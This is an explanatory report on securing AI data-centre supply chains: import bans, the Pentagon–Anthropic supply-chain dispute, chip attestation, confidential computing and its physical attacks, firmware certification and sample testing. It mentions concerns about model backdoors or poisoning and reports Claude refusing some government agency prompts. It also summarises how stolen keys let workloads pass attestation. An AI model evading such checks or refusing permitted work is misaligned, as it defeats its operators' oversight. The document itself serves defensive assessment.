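A government can exclude a product because of who makes or controls it (a supplier test), where it is made (an origin test) or what it can do (a function test). Many rules combine these tests.

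| Test | US example | What puts a product under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment | A link to a named company, or to one under a foreign adversary's control |
| Origin | Home routers made abroad | Place of manufacture and share of domestic parts, once security agencies have judged the whole category an unacceptable risk |
| Function | Power inverters that feed the grid and accept remote connections | Technical features of the model |

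None of these tests requires evidence that anybody has tampered with a particular device.

### Supplier bans and transaction reviews

Section 889 of the US defence authorisation law for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecoms and video equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. It also bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment, even for unrelated work. A cloud company could therefore lose federal business for using a Hikvision camera at a data centre. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the law for 2023 will restrict federal purchases of electronics that contain chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, YMTC or CXMT. Compliance will be harder to check than under Section 889, because a CXMT memory chip may be inside a module sold under another company's name. A hardware bill of materials would help identify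 such chips.

Congress named the companies in both laws, so an agency only has to trace the product to one of them. The US Department of Commerce has a broader power to review individual transactions, but must make a case each time. The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* sets out the procedure in force since February 2025. The technology must come from a person or company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or another unacceptable risk to national security. A private company in China could meet the first condition just by being subject to Chinese law, so most disputes are likely to concern the second.

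The rule covers hardware, software and cloud services, along with updates and repairs. Commerce issues an initial decision, and the parties can respond or propose safeguards. Commerce then consults other agencies before it prohibits the transaction or allows it, with or without conditions.

In 2026 the US government turned to a faster tool, the Covered List kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment. The list contains products that pose an unacceptable security risk. Its early entries named suppliers such as Huawei, but it now restricts entire categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*). The law firm Morgan Lewis describes an apparent policy of using the list in place of the Commerce Department's reviews (2026, *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach*).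 Goel, Inman and colleagues call the mechanism "brutally fast" and hard to undo in court (2026, *Tip of the Spear*).

### The inverter ban

An inverter turns direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced inverters with remote connections to the Covered List, whatever the maker's nationality. The government agencies behind the decision, quoted in an FCC fact sheet (2026), said that foreign firms could switch the inverters off, use them to collect data or give a foreign government remote access. The agencies also objected to the lack of a secure American supply chain, which would be a problem even if no foreign firm misused its inverters.

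A national security agency, an interagency group with suitable expertise, the Commerce Department or Congress makes this judgement, and the FCC must then list the equipment (Mayer Brown, 2026). The FCC refuses to authorise new models of listed equipment, and most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The inverter listing exempts federal government purchases.

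The July definition was a problem for data centres. An uninterruptible power supply, the site's backup battery system, contains an inverter, and many such systems have remote monitoring. Twenty-three days later the FCC narrowed the entry on the Pentagon's instructions. Under the August notice from the FCC (2026), the ban covers an inverter only if it meets two technical conditions:

- It operates in parallel with the public grid and sometimes delivers power to it.
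- It contains, or can accept, a component for remote communication, control, sensing or data collection, whether wired or wireless.

Removing the Wi-Fi card does not exempt equipment from the ban if the slot remains. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that ordinary uninterruptible power supplies and rectifiers are now less likely to fall under the ban. A site that sells stored power back to the grid should still check each model, although the FCC has not published a list of affected models.

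The Pentagon narrowed the entry because it found that inverters that cannot connect to the grid create only "local impacts", which operators can generally manage themselves. At an AI site, a local impact could be the loss of a whole hall of accelerators. The Pentagon was judging the effect on the grid, so the narrower entry does not establish that a data centre's backup power system is safe, and the operator still has to find out who can log in to that system.

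The origin half of the rule mostly measures component cost. An inverter counts as domestic if the maker builds it in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65 per cent of the total component cost, rising to 75 per cent for deliveries from 2029. A US-built inverter with $1,000 of parts passes today if $660 of them are American, even if the rest include a Chinese communications module, the part an attacker would most want to control. It fails this test if only $640 of the parts are American, even if the module is one of them. An inverter can also qualify through eligibility for a manufacturing tax credit. This route has some connection to security, because the credit excludes components made with material assistance from certain prohibited foreign entities.

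### Conditional approvals and older models

A maker that fails the origin test can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says the maker must name every owner with 5 per cent or more, give its directors' nationalities, disclose any foreign government support, and supply a detailed bill of materials and the origin of its firmware. This information would be useful to an assessor for any critical component.

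The application must also include a plan for manufacturing in the United States, with dates and planned spending. The Pentagon weighs this plan alongside the product's security, so it may refuse a company that makes a well-designed inverter but does not want to open an American factory. Approvals for drones and routers have so far gone mostly to companies from the United States and allied countries.

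Models that the FCC authorised before the listing remain legal to import, sell and use, but a new version needs a new authorisation. If a maker redesigns an old inverter to remove a hardware weakness, the improved version could therefore be banned while the old one remains legal. The FCC has reduced this problem for software by letting makers update the firmware of older models until at least 1 January 2029. Power equipment often stays in use well beyond that date, so a buyer should ask now what will happen to updates afterwards.

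An executive order of 26 August separately lets the Department of Energy prohibit or set conditions on transactions involving foreign-made equipment for the bulk power system, including large inverters. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the order depends on a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and could affect equipment already installed. A new inverter made by a German company in Germany might fail the FCC's test but be unaffected by the order. The order could cover a Chinese company's inverter installed in 2022 even if that inverter does not fail the FCC's test.

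### European and Chinese restrictions

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. The EU could then restrict suppliers established in those countries or controlled from them in critical sectors, including digital infrastructure, so data centres may be affected. A Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam would probably fall under such a rule, but would be treated like any other foreign factory under the American origin test. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it.

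In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on the rest. Chinese regulators had earlier summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. The policy on private buyers has been less steady. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers were blocking NVIDIA's H200 chip, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch. Much of this policy is unpublished guidance, so a buyer needs to check the current rules before each order. Even if the United States has licensed a chip for export to China, a Chinese data centre may not be allowed to install it.

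### Arguments for and against exclusion

The argument for excluding suppliers starts with the limits of testing. A laboratory can examine a few units of a product with millions of lines of firmware and still miss a hidden function. Even a thorough test no longer applies once the firmware is updated. If the supplier answers to a hostile government, the buyer is relying on that government not to use the supplier against it. Excluding the supplier removes this dependence without requiring anyone to find a backdoor.

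This is a good argument for a supplier test but a much weaker one for an origin test, because the company that writes and signs the updates may be in a different country from the factory. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy site, objects to origin tests on the grounds that equipment from a close ally does not raise the same concerns as equipment from elsewhere. Origin tests make more sense as protection against loss of supply, because domestic factories are less exposed than foreign ones to export bans and blockades.

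Cost is harder to judge. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts further proposed rules. The association opposes those rules, so it has a reason to choose high figures, but even about $1 billion a year is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres. Delay may be a heavier burden for an operator that has to redesign a power system around a different inverter.

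The rules give some support to the suspicion that these lists serve trade protection. The requirement for an American manufacturing plan has little to do with whether a given device is safe. In a clearer example, the Pentagon exempted the drones on its approved list from the FCC's ban because of "rigorous security testing", according to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*. Yet it set an end date for the exemption, now 1 January 2028, and justified that date by the need for a domestic drone industry. A government can reasonably want such an industry for security reasons, but a listing that mixes industrial aims with device security is poor evidence about the device. An assessor should record it as a legal restriction instead of a technical finding.

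The exemption also weakens the claim that testing cannot replace exclusion, because the Pentagon was willing to rely on testing for drones, at least for a while.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most serious objection to these powers is that governments may use them for political ends. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American company, made this concern concrete. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models since 2024, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formal notice followed on 4 March.

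Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that new data from the company could degrade the model, and that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also said that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and became hostile in the press.

Two courts reviewed the designation under different laws and reached opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) concerned section 3252 of the defence code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each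 new version. The government then argued instead that a future version could be poisoned. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the remaining difference was its trust in the company.

The court held that the law targets covert acts, and that open disagreement over a contract does not make a supplier an adversary. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found the procedure faulty because the Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail, and because Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract. Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive the day after the formal determination, saying the two sides were "very close".

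On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court applied section 4713 of the procurement code, which refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product's operation. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The Pentagon could not be sure the model would perform as needed. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

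The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, but the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Claude had refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. It also treated the military incident as a question from one executive, after which Anthropic confirmed it had no objection.

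Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation, arguing that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Buyers do have reason to worry that a product may refuse a task at a bad moment, but that is a risk to the availability of a service, and they can respond by choosing another supplier. The California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. A finding of suspected sabotage is much more serious, and the evidence for it here was thin. The court observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, so if that ability were sufficient grounds, the Pentagon could designate almost any of them.

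Earlier security approvals did not protect Anthropic from exclusion. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 the government approved Claude under FedRAMP's high baseline. A laboratory or cloud company with a valid certificate could likewise be excluded over a contract dispute. Customers outside government would learn little about the product's security from such an exclusion.

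Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, a contractor that runs Claude in a system for the Pentagon has to plan to remove it, even though a court has set aside the designation made under the other law.

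## Testing chips and firmware

A government list can keep a supplier's products out of a data centre, but operators need other checks to find out whether the accelerators they receive are genuine and which firmware they run. An operator can collect attestation reports from every machine or pay a laboratory to examine units closely. Attestation is easy to repeat but relies heavily on the chip vendor. Laboratory tests rely less on the vendor, but they take longer and usually cover only a sample.

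### From a key in the chip to a decryption key

Attestation begins in the factory. The chip maker puts a secret key into the accelerator, for example by burning it into tiny fuses, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can then check that a signature came from that chip.

When the machine starts, each link in the chain of trust, beginning with fixed code in the chip, calculates a hash of the next piece before running it. The root of trust combines each of these measurements with the result so far:

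> new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next piece)

A change to any piece therefore changes the final value, and software that runs later cannot put the expected value back.

Measurement only records what ran, whereas secure boot stops firmware from running if it lacks a valid signature. The Open Compute Project is an industry group that publishes hardware designs for data centres. Its secure boot design requires server components to hold a protected public key, use it to check each firmware signature, and have a way to revoke firmware that the maker signed earlier. Without revocation, an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because its signature would still be valid.

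To check a machine from outside, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its measurements, so an intruder cannot reuse an old report. The verifier checks the signature and the vendor's certificate, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the industry body Trusted Computing Group, points out that a verifier adds no security if it only writes results to a log that nobody reads. For a model owner, the natural response to a failed check is to withhold the decryption key. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), another industry group, describes how the owner can keep the keys in dedicated security hardware and release them only to a machine that matches the owner's policy. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the same sequence, with one service to validate the evidence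 and another to release the keys.

Suppose a laboratory sends encrypted weights to a rented server running firmware version 7. The vendor then discloses a flaw and issues version 8. The laboratory removes version 7 from its list of accepted versions, so the server won't get a key the next time it starts unless the cloud company has updated it. The list therefore needs regular updates. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists many flaws in AMD processor platforms, three of them rated high. The flaws affected four generations of Supermicro's servers, and some concerned AMD's confidential computing.

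Each step depends on somebody's honesty and competence:

| Step | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|
| Place the key in the chip | The chip vendor, its factory and anyone else who handles the keys |
| Measure each boot stage | The designers of the chip and its first, unchangeable code |
| Sign the report | The chip vendor, whose hardware has to keep the key secret |
| Compare with approved values | Whoever runs the verifier, and the firmware makers or auditors who supply the values |
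| Release the decryption key | Whoever runs the key service, and the makers of the software that receives the key |

The chip vendor is the hardest party to avoid trusting. If it signs malicious firmware, willingly or under government pressure, the machine can pass every check. According to the Trusted Computing Group, there is some protection when the vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, since they would have to collude. That protection disappears when a cloud company designs its own chips.

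A matching hash is also of little use to a customer unless somebody has examined the software behind it. Trusted Computing Group suggests either a single independent audit that all customers can rely on, or publishing the software with a public log of every version. The log doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, but it prevents an operator from installing a malicious version and hiding it afterwards.

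False alarms can undermine these checks in practice. The largest AI machines need almost every component to work, so one component that wrongly fails a check can put hardware worth millions of dollars out of use. Staff who see many such failures will be tempted to override them. An assessor should ask how many machines failed attestation in the past quarter, what caused each failure, and whether any of those machines kept running.

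### Confidential computing on current accelerators

Attestation shows which software started, and confidential computing is meant to keep everyone but the customer out while that software runs. On a server processor, the customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host operating system never holds. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

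NVIDIA extends this protection to its accelerators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts its link to the processor. In a machine with several GPUs, data sent between them is also encrypted. A remote customer checks an Intel report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the whole chain is valid.

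The need for two reports points to a weakness, since an attacker who defeats Intel's protection may reach the model without breaking anything in NVIDIA's chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the confidential virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and also has full power to configure the GPU. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues accordingly finds that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor.

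Thiergart and colleagues also find that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Academic designs often exclude them too. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large models, is designed on the assumption that Intel's processor and NVIDIA's H100 accelerator can be trusted. Its threat model excludes attackers who tamper with the memory connections or swap one GPU for another.

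Support for confidential computing has varied by product and software version. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed confidential modes for single Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and a separate protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). Stating that a chip "supports confidential computing" is therefore too vague for a training site's certificate. The certificate should name the mode and the number of accelerators covered, because a large model is spread over many of them.

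NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack, which is an improvement for models too large for one server. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between the GPUs. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of unencrypted work.

NVIDIA's claims for the rack do not settle either of the SL5 draft's objections. They cover how much the rack encrypts and how fast it runs, but not whether the accelerator can now deny access to a compromised processor. NVIDIA's general description of confidential computing still pairs a protected processor with a protected GPU. Encrypted links make eavesdropping harder, but they do not guarantee that the machine can withstand someone who opens it. NVIDIA also makes the Vera processor, so the buyer has fewer companies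 to trust but relies on one vendor for the evidence about both the processor and the GPU.

Even a flawless implementation would leave some attacks possible. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that isolation cannot fully prevent someone from copying a model through its answers, or correct a model trained on poisoned data. A malicious host may also learn something from side channels.

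### What the SL5 draft wants from future chips

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself from the server. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would cut off the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. After the calculation, it would encrypt the results and only then restore access. The order matters because a compromised server could read the data if it had even brief access while the data was unencrypted.

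Each accelerator would keep its keys in a component that the server cannot read. Accelerators would identify one another directly and encrypt everything they exchange. They would also reject firmware that the manufacturer had not signed, even if an intruder had full control of the server.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, already excludes the processor from its trusted components, so the idea is technically credible. But the idea would give the vendor more power, because customers who distrust the manufacturer's firmware could not install their own.

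Before accepting a delivery, the laboratory would test a sample of accelerators. Testers would check that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests should expose missing or broken features, but a chip with a hidden circuit that waits for a secret signal could pass all of them.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

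In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks on the protected memory of server processors that require physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail team, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD technology with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

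The more serious damage was to attestation. Some of the stolen keys sign attestation reports, so the team could use them to run AI workloads without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks. A valid report therefore no longer proved that a workload was running in a protected environment.

Intel and AMD published advisories but said that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model. That position is consistent, and customers who read the threat model had fair warning. It is much less satisfactory for a laboratory that bought confidential computing to guard against the cloud company's staff, some of whom can open the servers. RAND's guide for AI developers, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, still relays one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the 2025 results contradict.

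A software update will not remove the underlying weakness. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing it requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. The attacks are harder to carry out in a tightly guarded data centre, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine. The guards, cages and door logs that an ordinary physical audit checks therefore help make an attestation report believable.

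A site's guards cannot protect a similar server elsewhere, and an attacker who takes a key from that server might use it to produce reports that look genuine. A verifier should therefore accept reports only from machines in the site's own inventory. A specification that engineers from Google and AMD were due to present in October would help. The CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open hardware group, says it lets operators install their own identity certificates on devices, separate from the vendor's.

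Strong physical security may not be enough to protect older processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper on extracting the root attestation secret of AMD's Milan generation through software alone. An assessor should record the processor generation as well as whether attestation is switched on.

### Firmware and management controllers

A valid signature shows where firmware came from but is little evidence of its quality. In May 2026 CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026) listed a flaw in the remote management firmware of AMD's MI300X and MI300A accelerators. An attacker who already had high privileges could use it to read a limited section of memory. The entry recorded no exploitation, and AMD planned no fix. The flawed firmware is genuine and would pass a signature check, so an operator has to limit the damage in other ways, such as restricting who can reach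 the management functions.

The firmware of a server's management controller is harder to inspect because it usually arrives as one large signed image of many software packages. The signature covers the whole image, so attestation cannot easily show that one package is out of date. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed measuring each package separately and recording it in a public log, according to the CHIPS Alliance. An assessor could then look for a vulnerable package across thousands of servers without unpacking every image.

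AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project in 2022 to produce an open-source root of trust, the layer beneath the firmware, that companies can build into processors, accelerators and storage drives. The root of trust measures firmware and gives the device an identity. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, puts the complete subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, about 62 per cent of them for cryptography and key handling. This is tiny compared with an accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors, so outsiders have a realistic chance of reviewing it thoroughly.

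The Caliptra project publishes its designs, tests and results, and independent firms use formal verification to check mathematically that the designs have specified properties. Publication is a considerable advantage over a secret design, but it does not prove that a factory built the published circuit or that the chip maker connected it correctly to the rest of the chip. A flaw in Caliptra could also affect several vendors at once. Control of the project is less open than its code, because the four founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

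### The Open Compute Project's firmware reviews

Most firmware source code is not public, so customers depend on whoever is allowed to read it. In 2023 the Open Compute Project launched a review scheme called S.A.F.E., in which the vendor gives an approved security firm its source code, circuit diagrams and internal documents. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the procedure from a reviewer's perspective.

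The reviewer starts with a threat model and then works through up to three scopes. Scope 1 covers vulnerabilities that could compromise a component, and Scope 2 covers how components interact. Scope 3 tests resistance to physical attack, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip a check. In one recent review, the team quickly showed that such faults could plausibly bypass secure boot.

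The vendor receives a detailed report, fixes what it can and asks for a retest. The reviewer can then write a short public report on that combination of product and firmware. Later versions need another review, which focuses on the changes.

The scheme does not give a pass or fail result. The vendor decides whether to publish the report, but must publish it to claim the scheme's endorsement. Published reports are therefore likely to make the market look better than it is, and a missing report could mean either a bad result or no review. A large buyer can avoid this problem by requiring the detailed report as a condition of purchase.

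The scheme has been used on some relevant products. NCC Group, which helped create S.A.F.E. and is one of its approved reviewers, audited Caliptra's firmware. AMI obtained a review of the Community Edition of MegaRAC, its management controller firmware. According to Microsoft, AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short public report for an accelerator, the MI300X. The later flaw in that chip's management firmware shows why it is important to check which firmware and scopes a report covers.

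In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a list of security requirements for each type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* gives examples. Firmware signatures must resist future quantum computers, and an attacker must not be able to reinstall an older version of the firmware. Accelerators need a root of trust, which should withstand deliberate faults and side-channel attacks. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer explains whether it is still secure. Buyers can compare devices against the same requirements, though the result is still the reviewer's reasoned opinion. The article also advertises a review service, so its prediction that the two schemes will become the default for purchasing deserves some caution.

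### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Two older schemes do end in a certificate. Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, can cover almost any IT product. The developer writes a document called a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. Some kinds of product have a ready-made set of requirements, called a protection profile. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and documents, runs tests and searches for weaknesses. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

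Certificates may carry an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product with a higher level does not necessarily resist more kinds of attack. If an accelerator's security target excluded physical access, the chip could earn a certificate without anyone opening the case. Buyers should therefore read the security target first.

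FIPS 140-3 is an American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and hold keys. The module may be only a small part of the product on sale. Thales, which sells such modules, gives the example of a server in which only the internal encryption card is validated. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the report. Of the standard's four levels, Level 2 requires tampering to leave signs, and Level 3 adds stronger barriers and, if the module has a cover that can open, a circuit that erases the keys when it is opened.

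The certificate lists the level, current status and expiry date. NIST's *Certificate #4955*, for example, runs until January 2030. A certificate is not a recommendation, because the certification mark "does not imply product endorsement" (NIST, 2025).

NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 2, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, NVIDIA's consultant on the validation. The certificate dates from about the end of July 2026, judging by neighbouring numbers in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 had been on the list of products in laboratory testing since February 2024, so the process took roughly 29 months, and NVIDIA had brought out two newer generations by the end of it.

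Level 2 is also modest for this purpose. The SL5 draft requires at least Level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. The validation gives a buyer good reason to trust the H100's cryptography, but no evidence about the Intel or AMD processor that the chip's confidential mode relies on.

Other AI hardware is still being tested or reviewed. A security module for NVIDIA's Vera processor entered review on 16 September and was still under review in early November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). NIST's *IUT List* (2026), updated on 28 November, shows management controllers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, parts of Amazon's Nitro system, and modules from Google and Intel in laboratory testing. A place on this list shows only that the vendor has a contract and has delivered the module and its documents to the laboratory, so it is not evidence of certification.

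Much of the delay is time spent waiting for review. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, one Amazon Nitro security engine spent 377 days on NIST's list after its laboratory report arrived. It spent 329 of those days waiting for review and 25 in review, and the rest went to comments and final steps. Firmware changes much faster than this, so an operator may have to choose between the certified version and a newer one with a security fix. A site standard that requires the certified version should make an exception for urgent fixes.

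### How many chips to test

Certificates for a chip model say nothing about tampering with individual units, so a buyer may want to test part of each delivery. Let *p* be the share of altered chips and *d* the chance that the test detects an altered chip. The chance of finding at least one in *n* randomly chosen chips is:

> chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)^*n*

To reach a chosen confidence *C*, the buyer needs:

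> *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p* × *d*)

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the test never misses, a 95 per cent chance of finding one requires ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 chips. Fewer altered chips or a worse test quickly raises the number:

| Share altered | Test always detects | Test misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula assumes a very large supply. If one chip in a delivery of 10,000 has been altered, the chance of picking it equals the share tested, so the buyer has to test 9,500 chips for a 95 per cent chance of picking it. If the test misses half of altered chips, testing all 10,000 once gives only a 50 per cent chance of finding the altered one. Repeating the test helps if the misses are random, but not if the test cannot detect that kind of alteration.

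The main difficulty with hidden circuits is that a test may miss them. If 1 per cent of chips contain one and the test has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the buyer must test 29,956 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Some of the most thorough tests also destroy the chip. Even if the test never missed a hidden circuit, the buyer would need to destroy 299 accelerators, which would cost about $9 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

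The choice of samples can matter as much as their number. Suppose the 10,000 chips arrive in 100 crates and somebody has replaced every chip in one crate. Testing one chip from each crate would find the fraud with 100 perfect tests, about a third of the number in the table. A single perfect test would find an alteration to the design. The supplier should never choose the samples, since a dishonest one would send good chips.

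After 299 clean tests, an alteration rate of 1 per cent would probably have shown up, but a rate of 0.1 per cent would have escaped notice about three times in four. The result does not mean that the delivery is 95 per cent likely to be clean, as buyers may suppose. A capable state that wants to steal one model may need very few altered chips, so sampling is a much better defence against counterfeiters than against spies.

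### Verification without mutually trusted chips

The trust problem is worst between rival governments. If the United States and China agreed to limit certain AI work, neither would accept a report signed by the other's chips. One proposal for such agreements is designed to work without an accelerator that both sides trust. It cites research in which a chip was sabotaged without adding circuits or changing its layout, making the sabotage almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

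The proposal is instead to attach recording devices to the network cables of existing data centres. These devices would send the other country only hashes of the traffic, while the host country would store the traffic itself. Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to supply the matching data to a sealed computer system on its own site. That system would check whether the work complied with the agreement and release only an answer in an agreed format.

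Each country supplies processors that it trusts and compares their results with those from the other side's processors. Both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which inspectors can take apart. Sampling works better here than for altered chips, because a country that cheats has to escape detection month after month, and it may lose more from being caught once than it gained by cheating.

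The case against relying on mutually trusted chips is strong for treaties, where each side has to assume that the other's vendors answer to the other's government, but weaker for an ordinary site certificate. A laboratory that already trusts NVIDIA to make its accelerators takes on little extra risk by trusting NVIDIA's attestation keys too. It also needs a way to keep weights secret, which recording traffic does not provide. A certifier could still use independent recorders on the cables to check an operator's account of its network without relying on the accelerators' firmware.

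The scheme is still a working draft. It needs guards, cameras and inspections to stop the host from bypassing the recorders. Innocent faults could also make a hash fail to match, so the two governments would need an agreed way to tell a malfunction from cheating. The scheme cannot detect work at a data centre the inspectors do not know about.

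## Checking software, models and data before they enter

Attestation can show which software a machine started, but staff have to decide beforehand whether that software should run there. They make this decision often, because a training cluster depends on several layers of software that keep changing. Guo and Tomlinson list system software, development kits, deep-learning libraries and tools for managing the machines.

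The damage a flaw can do depends on which software layer it is in. Accelerator drivers run inside the core of the operating system, where malicious code could read almost anything on the server. Orchestration tools such as Kubernetes and Slurm decide which programs run on which machines, so an intruder who controls them can start a job anywhere in the cluster. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch usually have fewer privileges, but they handle the model weights directly. They also depend on many smaller packages, some written by volunteers unknown to the operator.

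### One update, from source code to the cluster

Suppose a laboratory wants the new version of an open-source library that feeds training data to its accelerators. An engineer first confirms that the package comes from the project's real repository, since attackers publish lookalikes whose names differ by a letter. The engineer then records the version and its hash in a lock file, and the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match.

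The laboratory next checks whether a second developer reviewed each change to the source code, which the project's public history usually shows. For software with high privileges, the laboratory should also read the differences between the old and new versions itself, though it could not do this for every small package.

A build system then turns the source code into the package that people install. An intruder in the build system can add code that no reviewer sees, so each build should start on a clean machine that holds only the credentials it needs. The project signs the package, and the laboratory verifies the signature.

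When the package arrives, the laboratory checks the package's list of parts against databases of known vulnerabilities. These databases do not list new malware, so staff then use the package in a short training job, in a staging area with no internet access and no real credentials. They watch for behaviour that a data loader does not need, such as searching for passwords, though malware that detects the test may remain inactive.

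Finally, someone other than the engineer approves that exact hash and copies the package to an internal store, which is the only place the cluster installs software from. An assessor can test the procedure by picking one library on a running server and asking for the record of each step.

The procedure works less well for a closed-source driver because the laboratory cannot read the source code or inspect the build. It has to rely on the vendor's signature, the list of parts and its own staging tests.

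### Software bills of materials

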